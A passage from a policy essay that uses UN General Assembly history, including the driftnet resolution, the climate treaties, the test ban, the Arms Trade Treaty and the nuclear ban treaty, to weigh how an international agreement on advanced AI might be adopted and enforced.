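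But the trade threat does not explain everything. The United States had been able to threaten import bans over driftnets since 1987, but it imposed none when it certified South Korea and Taiwan. As late as October 1991, President Bush postponed a decision on sanctions against both for illegal fishing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Argue Against Ban on Drift Nets*. Unilateral embargoes were also open to legal challenge. That year a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, found that an American ban on Mexican tuna broke trade rules. The resolution made sanctions easier to defend, because the United States could say it was enforcing a date the other governments had accepted.

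The Assembly also shaped the content of the rule. American law had started with monitoring, out of concern for American fish in the North Pacific. The resolutions set one deadline for every ocean and every species, and gave other bodies a text to adopt. ICCAT (1990), the commission that manages Atlantic tuna, endorsed the first resolution within a year, and the Pacific and Indian Ocean commissions later adopted their own bans.

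The evidence therefore supports the limited claim that a non-binding text can change behaviour when a strong state is willing to punish those who ignore it. That willingness depends on the state's own reasons for acting. Fishermen in Alaska, Washington and Oregon wanted the Asian fleets gone, and a lobbyist for the Japanese industry accused the Bush administration of serving them. The United States also gave up little, since Americans used driftnets mainly near their own coast and the resolution covered only the high seas. A state with no such interest might have supported the resolution without enforcing it.

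### What carries over to AI

Advanced AI most resembles driftnet fishing in how few governments are involved. Three controlled the squid fleets, and two have authority over most of the leading AI developers.

AI training is harder to detect than driftnet fishing. An aircraft can spot a 40-kilometre net or the boat hauling it in, and the United States tracked boats by satellite under the monitoring agreements. A satellite can also find a large data centre, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Japan accepted observers on its boats because refusing them put its fish exports at risk, and an AI developer's government would need a similarly strong reason to let inspectors in.

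Advanced AI also has fewer substitutes than driftnets did. The ban removed one way of catching squid, and crews could still use jigs, though less efficiently. The Japanese government could afford to consider compensating the people who lost their work. A government that believes the most capable AI will decide its economic or military position has no comparable alternative. A rule against one way of developing AI, such as releasing a powerful model without testing it for specified dangers, would be closer to the driftnet ban than a limit on how capable models may become would be.

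The greatest difference is who could enforce the rule. In 1991 the United States had the most valuable market, wanted the ban, and had almost no fleet to lose. In AI, it has both the strongest means of pressure, through its chips and cloud services, and the largest share of the activity that a rule would restrict. No other government can threaten it as it threatened Japan. Its leverage over China is limited even in fishing. According to Oceana's *NOAA's Report Outlines Progress in Fight Against IUU Fishing*, China was one of three countries that the US government found had failed to act on illegal fishing after it identified them in 2023. A resolution on AI with American backing could therefore influence countries that depend on American technology, but the United States would have to choose to apply it to its own companies.

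## Climate change, from a scientific panel to a treaty almost every state joined

On driftnets, the United States pressed for a rule that placed little burden on it. But it was the largest emitter of greenhouse gases when governments began to negotiate on climate change, so any serious rule would affect its power stations, cars and farms.

Proposals for governing AI most often copy the climate process. Two UN agencies founded a scientific panel in 1988. The Assembly endorsed it, then started negotiations, and in 1992 governments signed a framework convention that every UN member eventually joined. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about two thirds higher than they were in the early 1990s. Researchers disagree about how much higher they would be without the agreements.

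### From Malta's proposal to the Rio treaty

Malta brought climate change to the Assembly in 1988 under the title "Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind". The idea of common heritage had helped keep the space powers out of the Moon Agreement, and the Assembly did not take it up. In the UN General Assembly's *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), resolution 43/53, governments instead called climate change a "common concern of mankind", which implied a shared problem without shared ownership. The resolution passed without a vote.

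In the same text the Assembly endorsed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had just set up. It asked the two agencies to have the panel review the science, the likely social and economic effects and the possible responses. It also asked for "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention". The Assembly did not choose the panel's members, but it linked the panel's work to a possible treaty from the start.

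The IPCC does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess the published literature in three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and ways to limit warming. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which urges a leading AI research conference to learn from the IPCC, points out that this slow procedure has an advantage, since governments are not supposed to reopen a summary's content in the climate talks once they have endorsed it.

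In its first report, in 1990, the panel was certain that human activity was raising greenhouse gas concentrations and that this would warm the planet. It did not expect observations to confirm the effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Governments started negotiating before scientists could show that emissions had caused the warming so far.

The Assembly issued the mandate in December 1990, again without a vote, in resolution 45/212, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind*. It created a negotiating committee under its own authority, open to all member states, to prepare "an effective framework convention". It also set up a voluntary fund to help developing countries take part, according to the Asian Development Bank's summary, *General Assembly Resolution 45/212, Protection of Global Climate*.

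The Assembly wanted the text ready for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The committee first met in February 1991 and adopted the convention on 9 May 1992, according to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. Fifteen months is very quick for a treaty of this breadth, and the fixed date probably helped, since few leaders wanted to arrive in Rio with nothing to sign. By the end of the summit, 154 states and the European Economic Community had signed. The convention entered into force in March 1994.

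### What near-universal membership cost

The negotiators argued over binding targets and timetables for carbon dioxide, money and technology for poorer countries, and how duties should differ between rich and poor, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. They settled on modest duties for all countries and somewhat heavier ones for the rich. The convention's objective is to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it does not define a dangerous level. All parties must report their emissions, run national climate programmes and cooperate on research. Industrialised countries must also adopt policies with the "aim" of returning emissions to 1990 levels. That wording is too loose to count as a binding target, which the United States had refused to accept. The richest countries must help pay for the others, and how far developing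 countries carry out their duties depends on whether they receive that money.

On these terms almost every government had a reason to join. Developing countries accepted no limits and gained a claim on finance. Small island states got a forum where they could press for more, and oil exporters got a seat in talks they hoped to slow. The United States kept control of its energy policy. Its Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1992, and it became the first industrialised country to ratify, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the later American withdrawal.

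Wide membership also made later decisions harder. The parties have never agreed on a voting rule, so they run their annual conferences under draft rules of procedure and decide by consensus. In November 2026 the conference in Antalya, Turkey, ran two days late and failed to adopt its main political text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text, which had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for demanding more than many developing countries could accept. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries.

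The parties adopted decisions in Antalya on finance, adaptation and other items. They could not agree to reform how they make decisions, because changing the consensus rule would require consensus.

### Binding targets in Kyoto, self-set targets in Paris

The convention left binding limits to later agreements. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, and set none for developing countries. According to the OECD's *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years*, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent, and could not take part in emissions trading until it had done so.

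The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, before the text was final, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. President Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 but did not send it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol could enter into force only if the industrialised countries that ratified it accounted for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, it needed Russia's ratification to reach that threshold, and it did not take effect until 2005.

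The penalties also worked only against countries that stayed. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, gave notice of withdrawal in 2011. Japan and Russia took on no targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. Countries were so slow to ratify the amendment creating that period that it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the period's last day.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped negotiated targets. Each government sets its own, submits a new one every five years and reports on its progress, but has no legal duty to meet its target. Each new target should go further than the last, but the OECD notes that only peer pressure supports that expectation.

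This design brought in China and India, which had no limits under Kyoto. It also let President Obama join without Senate approval, because he took the view that Paris placed no binding obligations on the United States that would require it. His successors also acted without Senate approval. President Trump left in 2020, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump gave notice again on his return to office. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025).

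### Did the agreements reduce emissions?

In the Kyoto Protocol's first period, the countries with targets emitted about 22 per cent less than in 1990, far exceeding the 5 per cent cut they had promised. But much of that fall happened in Russia and eastern Europe when their economies collapsed in the early 1990s, before anyone had drafted the protocol.

Economists use the synthetic control method to separate the treaty's effect from such accidents. For a country with a target, they combine countries without targets into a weighted mix whose emissions followed a similar path before the treaty, then use that mix to estimate what the country would have emitted without the treaty. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, applied the method to the major emitters with binding targets and found very little evidence of a reduction. Maamoun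 (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a version that can assess many countries together and found that the ratifying countries emitted about 7 per cent less than they would have without the protocol.

The second result is more favourable partly because it captures a collective effect that country-by-country comparisons can miss. It may still overstate the treaty's effect, because governments that accepted targets tended to be already inclined to cut emissions, and some of the fall may reflect factories moving to countries without targets. Even a real 7 per cent cut would have been small compared with the growth in emissions from China, which had no Kyoto target and now produces 32 per cent of global fossil carbon dioxide.

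Paris is harder still to assess, because nearly every state joined, leaving no useful comparison group. The OECD asked experts to imagine a world without the agreement, and received responses from 70 government experts in 64 countries and 178 experts outside government. The government experts' average agreement that cutting emissions was a national priority rose from about 66 per cent for 2015 to 84 per cent for 2024. They estimated that it would have been between 50 and 60 per cent without Paris. Those outside government thought the agreement's main contribution had been to protect climate policy from fading attention, not to raise ambition. Many respondents work on climate policy and so have reason to believe that it matters. The survey also measured opinions about priorities, not changes in emissions.

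Emissions data give a mixed picture. University of Washington's *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough* (2025) describes a study that found progress since 2015, but not enough to offset economic growth. The Paris goal is to keep warming well below 2°C. *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?* projects 2.1°C if all countries meet their pledges and then keep improving at the same rate for 70 years. UNEP's latest projections are higher, at 2.6°C by 2100 if countries keep their promises and 2.8°C if they continue on their current path (Borenstein, 2026, *UN projections say world is losing ground*).

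But emissions growth has slowed. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* found that total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation, grew by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 per cent in the decade before. It projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because the Iran conflict cut oil use. The slowdown coincides with the years since the Paris Agreement, but solar power, wind power and electric vehicles account for much of it. China accounts for half the emissions avoided through these technologies, and its government had industrial reasons to promote them. The climate agreements probably helped by giving investors and ministries a common direction, but nobody has shown convincingly how much.

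### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to leave 66 international bodies, including the convention and the IPCC, in a memorandum whose full title calls them "contrary to the interests of the United States" (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The United States gave formal notice on 27 February 2026 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). Because the treaty requires a year's notice, the country remains a party until 27 February 2027. No other country has announced that it will leave the convention.

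Whether a president can leave a treaty that the Senate approved is an open question in American law, though the mainstream view is that he can. Lawyers also disagree about how the United States could rejoin. Carbon Brief quotes some who think a future president could still rely on the Senate's 1992 consent, and a specialist on climate negotiations who thinks the Senate would have to vote again.

In practice the US government had already stopped taking part. In 2025 it did not report its emissions, pay its contribution or send a delegation to the annual climate conference. The United States had typically paid about 22 per cent of the convention secretariat's core budget, and private donors led by Michael Bloomberg promised to cover the gap.

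The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, so a government leaves by ceasing to participate. In March 2025 the United States missed a plenary session for the first time since 1988. That matters for funding, because it has provided around 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, about $67 million. The absence has affected the science less so far, because other institutions nominated American scientists, and 55 authors of the next assessment's working group reports have American affiliations. But the American government will have no say over the wording of the reports' summaries.

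The convention, the Paris Agreement and the panel all remain in place, and no wave of withdrawals has followed. The change in American policy has done more harm by raising emissions than by weakening institutions. UNEP estimates that it will add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100. In 2025, emissions rose in 124 countries, and the United States accounted for 70 per cent of their combined increase.

The United States can also obstruct from outside. In 2025 it threatened governments with tariffs and visa restrictions if they backed an International Maritime Organization plan to cut shipping emissions, and the organisation postponed the plan. The same kind of trade pressure made the driftnet resolution work in 1991.

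### How far the comparison with AI holds

Advocates of an AI treaty often start with the science. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) presents the IPCC as a blueprint for AI governance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the policy researchers Pouget and Dennis, who hold that "shared scientific understanding" was a precondition for progress on climate. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI as well.

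The climate timetable would be far too slow for AI. The IPCC has produced six full assessments in 37 years. The convention entered into force just over five years after the Assembly's first climate resolution, and the first binding limits on emissions applied from 2008, twenty years after the resolution. Leading AI developers replace their best models within months. A treaty on the climate schedule would have to leave its technical thresholds to a body that could revise them quickly, which would be hard to do by consensus among nearly 200 parties. Delay is also easier to recover from in climate policy. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so late cuts cost more but still help, whereas a late rule on AI would not undo the earlier publication of model weights.

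Scientists agree less about AI than about climate change, but governments can act before agreement is complete. They adopted the 1992 climate convention after an IPCC report that left open whether human-caused warming was already visible. However, the IPCC could rely on well-understood physics, and its scientists could measure the atmosphere without oil companies' permission. AI researchers have no equally accepted theory of how dangerous capabilities arise, and much of the evidence is held by the companies that build the models. Governments may also soften an AI panel's findings. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that the IPCC's consensus rule exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates of risk. They expected an AI panel to face similar pressure, because developers have strong reasons to play down the risks of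 their own systems.

AI looks easier to govern than climate change in one respect, because fewer parties matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI involves more diverse actors than climate change, which is true of the people who use AI but not of those who train the most capable models. China and the United States together produced about 37 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2024, based on UNEP figures reported by JST, Japan's science and technology agency, and the global total of 57.7 billion tonnes in Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. AI compute is far more concentrated in the same two countries, so an AI agreement would not have to accept weak duties in order to attract every state, as the climate convention did. But each absence would matter more. The climate regime can continue without the United States, with perhaps a tenth of a degree of extra warming, while an AI treaty without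 it would leave out most of the field.

Emissions are easier to measure than AI risk. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, and outsiders can estimate a country's energy emissions fairly closely from its fuel use, even if its government stops reporting. AI risk has no such unit. Governments could count chips or the computing power used in a training run, but two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly in what they can do and how safely they behave. A Kyoto-style cap would therefore have to limit computing power, which is only a rough proxy for danger.

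Paris-style pledges would be easier to agree on, because each government could decide which safety tests its own developers must run. But peer pressure works only if other governments can check whether a country has kept its pledge, and for AI they could not do that without the companies' cooperation.

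## Nuclear tests and the arms trade, where votes replaced consensus

Parties to the climate convention still decide by consensus, but supporters of two arms control treaties avoided that requirement by moving the decision to the General Assembly, which can decide by majority. India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at talks in Geneva in 1996, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference in New York in 2013. Other governments then took the unchanged texts to the Assembly, which adopted them by 158 votes to 3 and 154 votes to 3.

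Thirty years after the vote, the test ban is still not in force, yet only three countries have openly tested a nuclear weapon in that time. The Arms Trade Treaty took effect within two years, but there is much less evidence that it changed what states do. The United States voted for both treaties and has ratified neither.

### India's veto in Geneva

In 1954, India became the first country to propose a ban on nuclear tests. In December 1995 it supported resolution 50/65, in which the Assembly called for a treaty that states could sign by the following autumn. That call passed by 166 votes to none, with only China abstaining, according to a UN press release on the debate carried by ScienceBlog (1996).

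The drafting took place in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that decides by consensus, and India turned against the text there. Its UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, objected in the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996) that the five recognised nuclear powers had refused to discuss a timetable for giving up their weapons, and that the draft let them keep improving those weapons by means other than explosions. RFE/RL (1996) reported that the US disarmament ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it only wanted to keep its own nuclear option. India's nuclear tests two years later supported his claim, although Shah was also right that weapons development would continue without explosions.

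India announced on 20 August 1996 that it would veto the treaty. Three days later IPS's *DISARMAMENT* (1996) reported that Australia would submit it to the Assembly itself. Shah objected that resolution 50/65 allowed the Assembly to resume its session only to endorse a treaty approved in Geneva, and the Geneva conference had approved none. He also accused the other side of a double standard, because when one or two countries had used the same consensus rule to block a committee on eliminating nuclear weapons, the large majority that wanted the committee had not taken the matter to the Assembly.

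The complaint was fair, but it gave India no legal way to stop the vote, because the consensus rule bound the Geneva conference and the Assembly votes under the Charter. Shah argued that the treaty should need a two-thirds majority, and it got far more than that. The UN General Assembly's voting record, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996), shows 158 for, 3 against and 5 abstaining on 10 September, with 19 members not voting. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty* (2026) notes that only Libya and Bhutan, whose foreign policy India then guided, joined India in voting against.

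### Forty-four vetoes in place of one

Under the treaty's Article XIV, the ban takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states took part in the Geneva talks and had nuclear power or research reactors, so they had at least some of the means to build a bomb. Britain, China and Russia insisted on the rule because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test.

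Shah said the negotiators suddenly changed the clause on entry into force after India announced that it would not sign. He called this "implied coercion", since a treaty that most of the world wanted could not now take effect without India's signature. India asked for the formula in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any 65 ratifications were enough. The other negotiators refused and, in his words, gave 44 countries "an unwanted veto".

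The Assembly then adopted the text as it stood, because changing the clause would have reopened the bargain among the nuclear powers. India could no longer block the treaty's adoption, but it and 43 other states could each still keep the treaty from taking effect.

Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing, according to a joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

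Some of these governments have cited another country's absence to justify their own. Pakistan had hinted that it might sign, but its ambassador said during the Assembly debate that it could not while India kept its nuclear option (IPS, 1996). The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48. A United Nations briefing the next day warned that this might put Russian and Chinese ratification in question (United Nations, 1999). Russia ratified anyway, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that it later withdrew its ratification, citing the American failure to ratify as its reason.

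Membership is otherwise close to universal. Bjertén (2025), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, counted 187 signatures and 178 ratifications. The Dutch government's Treaty Database shows that Tonga added one of each in July 2026. Tonga is not among the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, so its ratification brings that no closer. Governments that have ratified meet about every two years to urge the others to do so, but they cannot waive the requirement.

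### A monitoring system without a treaty in force

The signatories began building the means to verify the treaty without waiting for it to take effect. In November 1996 they set up a Preparatory Commission, whose staff in Vienna now run most of what the treaty provides for. The commission's *Annual Report 2025* (CTBTO, 2026) describes a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries.

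| Technology | Stations planned | Certified by end of 2025 | What the stations pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | 155 | Shock waves through the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound waves through the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles and gases |

Seismologists can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks slide past each other, which produces a different mix of waves. Comparing arrival times at several stations gives the location. But the waves alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical.

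The radionuclide stations can supply that proof. They draw air through filters and test it for the products of nuclear fission, including radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test site because it hardly reacts with rock. Analysts use weather records to work out where the air came from. A station in northern Canada detected xenon about two weeks after North Korea's first test in 2006, which had a yield below one kiloton, and analysts traced the gas back to North Korea. The method has limits because nuclear reactors and medical isotope factories also release xenon, so the commission has placed mobile detectors in Japan to measure the normal background.

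Stations send their data to Vienna in near real time. Software groups the signals into probable events, analysts review them, and every signatory receives both the raw data and the results. Each government decides for itself whether a suspicious event was a test.

This costs about $139 million a year. Signatories had paid roughly 84 per cent of their 2025 dues by the end of that year, down from about 94 per cent a year earlier. The nuclear powers outside the treaty have kept cooperating. In 2025 the CTBTO certified an infrasound station in China and held a training course for station operators in Russia, two years after Russia withdrew its ratification.

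The main thing missing is inspection. The treaty allows short-notice visits to the site of a suspicious event, but only once it is in force. Until then, nobody can inspect a site without the host government's permission.

### Near-compliance, and why it may not last

Governments set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before 1996, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Since the Assembly's vote, three countries have announced a total of 17. India declared five and Pakistan six in May 1998, and North Korea carried out six between 2006 and 2017. They are the only three countries on the list of 44 that never signed. No signatory is confirmed to have tested after signing.

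That pattern fits the view that signing restrains governments, since a test would plainly breach a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. But governments that meant to test had good reason not to sign, so the same pattern would appear even if the treaty had no effect.

The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before the treaty talks began. The talks probably mattered more for France and China. France ended its final series of tests in January 1996, and China tested until July, weeks before the vote. China had carried out about 45 tests, compared with roughly a thousand by the United States, so it had the most to learn from continuing. Its decision to stop that summer is hard to explain without the approaching treaty.

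The nuclear powers also had other ways to maintain their weapons, such as computer models, data from past tests and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a fusion plant under construction in New Mexico that should expose weapons parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast by the end of the decade. The plant is meant to help check old warheads and also new designs, which India complained about in 1996.

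Not testing also suits the United States, which has the most test data. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) quotes experts who agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, others would follow and get a chance to catch up. The ban has therefore lasted partly because the leading power gives up little by observing it. The treaty helped by making tests politically damaging, and the monitoring network helped by making large ones nearly impossible to hide.

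Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not say how small an explosion counts. The five recognised nuclear powers all interpret this as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. A very weak explosion of that kind may escape detection, especially if a country sets it off inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shock, a technique called decoupling.

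The restraint has been under pressure since late 2025, when President Trump ordered the US Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the department does not test nuclear weapons and that later statements from the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify the order. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, according to Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

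In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very low-yield nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association calls the seismic data inconclusive, and inspectors cannot visit the site. As part of its response, the United States has worked on detection. On 30 September 2026 its nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to spot low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the blast mimicked a decoupled nuclear one. In October 2026 no state was openly violating the ban.

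### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Assembly started work on an arms trade treaty in 2006, with only the United States voting against. The Obama administration changed the American position in 2009, on condition that the negotiating conference decide by consensus. In 2013, three adversaries of the United States used that consensus rule to block the conference from adopting the treaty.

On 28 March 2013 the president of the arms trade treaty conference, Peter Woolcott of Australia, ruled that there was no consensus because Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Costa Rica introduced the treaty text in the Assembly, which adopted it five days later. China, India and Russia were among the 23 states that abstained, as MercoPress' *UN approves first-ever historic arms trade treaty* (2013) reported.

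The United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say 'Yes'* (2013) records the objections to the Arms Trade Treaty. Iran wanted a ban on arming foreign occupiers, and Syria wanted one on arming armed groups. North Korea objected to exporters judging their customers' human rights records. Cuba, which abstained, complained that some countries had "forced" a decision. Nicaragua warned that adopting the treaty by vote would lose the chance of universal membership.

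The treaty covers small arms and seven categories of major weapons, from tanks to missiles. Article 6 forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows that the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. For other exports, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess beforehand whether the arms could undermine peace or help someone commit serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The treaty has no inspectors to check these assessments.

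The Arms Trade Treaty needed ratification by any 50 states to enter into force, so no single government could block it. It took effect on 24 December 2014.

### Which exporters joined, and what changed

France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom joined the Arms Trade Treaty early. The United States signed in September 2013, but the Senate never voted on ratification. In 2019 President Trump told a gun owners' convention that he would withdraw the signature, and his government notified the UN that it did not intend to become a party. He presented the treaty as a threat to American gun rights, although it leaves domestic gun ownership to national law.

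China abstained in the 2013 vote but joined the treaty in July 2020, a year after the American reversal. By then, membership let it present itself as a more dependable supporter of the UN than the United States. Russia and India have never signed.

The United States supplied 43 per cent of the major weapons delivered worldwide from 2020 to 2024 and Russia about 8 per cent, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, so roughly half of the trade came from two exporters outside the treaty. China and the five European exporters together supplied about a third.

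It is hard to tell whether the treaty changed what its members sold. A 2008 EU rule with similar criteria already bound the European exporters, so they would have done much of what they do under the treaty anyway. Total sales are a poor guide because they rise and fall with wars and defence budgets. Individual decisions provide better evidence, but it is mixed.

Britain and France kept supplying arms to Saudi Arabia during its air campaign in Yemen, despite repeated reports of strikes on civilians. In 2019 an English court found that the British government had acted unlawfully by failing to assess past violations properly. The government made a new assessment and resumed licensing arms exports the following year. In 2025 Amnesty International reported that recently made Chinese guided bombs and howitzers had reached the war in Sudan, probably through the United Arab Emirates.

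The clearest restraint came from the Netherlands, where an appeal court in February 2024 ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel, citing both the EU rule and the treaty. The Dutch Supreme Court later told the government to reassess the licence itself but kept the exports on hold in the meantime. The case shows that the treaty can matter where national courts are willing to apply it. The halt may not have reduced Israel's supply much, because the F-35 is an American programme and the United States is not bound by the treaty.

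The United States has since also opposed texts that ask for far less. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms by 178 votes to 1. Only the United States voted against, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対*. From 2022 to 2025 the same resolution passed without a vote.

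### What a vote takes from a blocker, and what it leaves

Moving a treaty to the Assembly stops an objecting state from blocking adoption of the text, but that state can still refuse to join. The move therefore achieves more when the treaty can work without the objector. Iran, North Korea and Syria were minor arms exporters, so an arms trade treaty could achieve much without them. A test ban that left India free to test was much less useful to the nuclear powers, so they insisted on the clause that later stalled the treaty.

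Supporters also usually turn to a vote only after spending years weakening the text to win over reluctant states. The Assembly then adopts the weakened version because the sponsors fear that amendments would break up their majority. Woolcott described the arms trade text as a compromise meant to win consensus, so it kept the concessions even though consensus had failed.

Nicaragua's warning that a vote would put off potential members has not held up well. China abstained but later joined, while the United States voted yes but later left. Domestic politics and rivalry seem to have mattered more than how the treaty was adopted. The case for voting is weaker when the objectors are the states the rule is mainly meant to restrain. The Assembly can outvote them, as it did with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but it cannot make them join.

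For advanced AI, the objectors that matter would be the United States and China. A treaty that required any 50 ratifications could take effect within two years without either of them. But each government will probably refuse limits on its own developers unless the other accepts them too, so negotiators may have to require ratification by both. Either could then hold up the treaty for everyone else, as any of the 44 states can with the test ban. Requiring ratification by two particular states is still far less risky than requiring it from 44. The Outer Space Treaty required it from three and took effect within nine months, because those three had already agreed on the text.

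A treaty can soften such a condition. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, had a demanding entry-into-force rule but let each state waive it and be bound at once. Most of the region did so decades before the last country joined. An AI treaty could similarly let willing governments start with duties that do not depend on their rivals, such as reporting serious incidents, and delay limits on training until both leading powers had ratified.

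Governments could also begin monitoring before a treaty is in force, as the test-ban signatories did, but only part of their approach would work for AI. Seismic waves and xenon cross borders, so the commission can detect a test in a country that refuses to cooperate. A training run sends out no comparable signal, so monitoring one would be much more like on-site inspection, the one part of the test-ban system that cannot operate until the treaty is in force.

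## The ban on nuclear weapons, without the states that have them

In 2017 a conference convened by the General Assembly adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the ban treaty) by 122 votes to 1, and it took effect in January 2021. The large majority of governments that negotiated it knew that the nuclear-armed states would stay away. None of those nine states took part in the talks, and none has joined since.

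Those nine states have about as many usable warheads today as they had in 2017. The treaty's supporters, who did not expect quick disarmament, hope to make nuclear weapons so disreputable that investors stop funding them, allied governments stop relying on them and the owners eventually give them up. They cite the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as precedents. So far the treaty has influenced some investors but has had little visible effect on allied governments and almost none on the owners.

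### How the majority got its negotiations

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. Many governments came to believe that the five were not keeping their promise. In 2013 and 2014 Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on how nuclear explosions affect people and the environment, which moved the discussion away from military strategy. After the last conference, Austria launched the Humanitarian Pledge, whose endorsers called for measures to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons" (Fihn, 2022, *Address to the opening session of the First Meeting of States Parties*). The gap was that treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but none banned nuclear weapons. At the time,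 Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of groups that lobbied alongside these governments.

The supporters then turned to the Assembly, which set up a working group open to all states. The group met in Geneva in 2016 without the nuclear-armed states and voted to recommend that negotiations begin in 2017. The First Committee approved the plan on 27 October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions (Reif 2016, *Controversial Nuclear Ban Talks to Begin*). The United States had urged its NATO allies in writing to vote no rather than abstain. Among the nuclear-armed states, Britain, France, Israel, Russia and the United States voted against; China, India and Pakistan abstained; and North Korea voted in favour.

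The full Assembly gave the conference its mandate on 23 December 2016 in resolution 71/258. The voting record, the UN General Assembly's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016), shows 113 votes for, 35 against and 13 abstentions, with 32 members not voting. The resolution placed the conference under the Assembly's own rules of procedure, so a majority could decide and no opponent could block the text the way India had blocked the test ban in Geneva.

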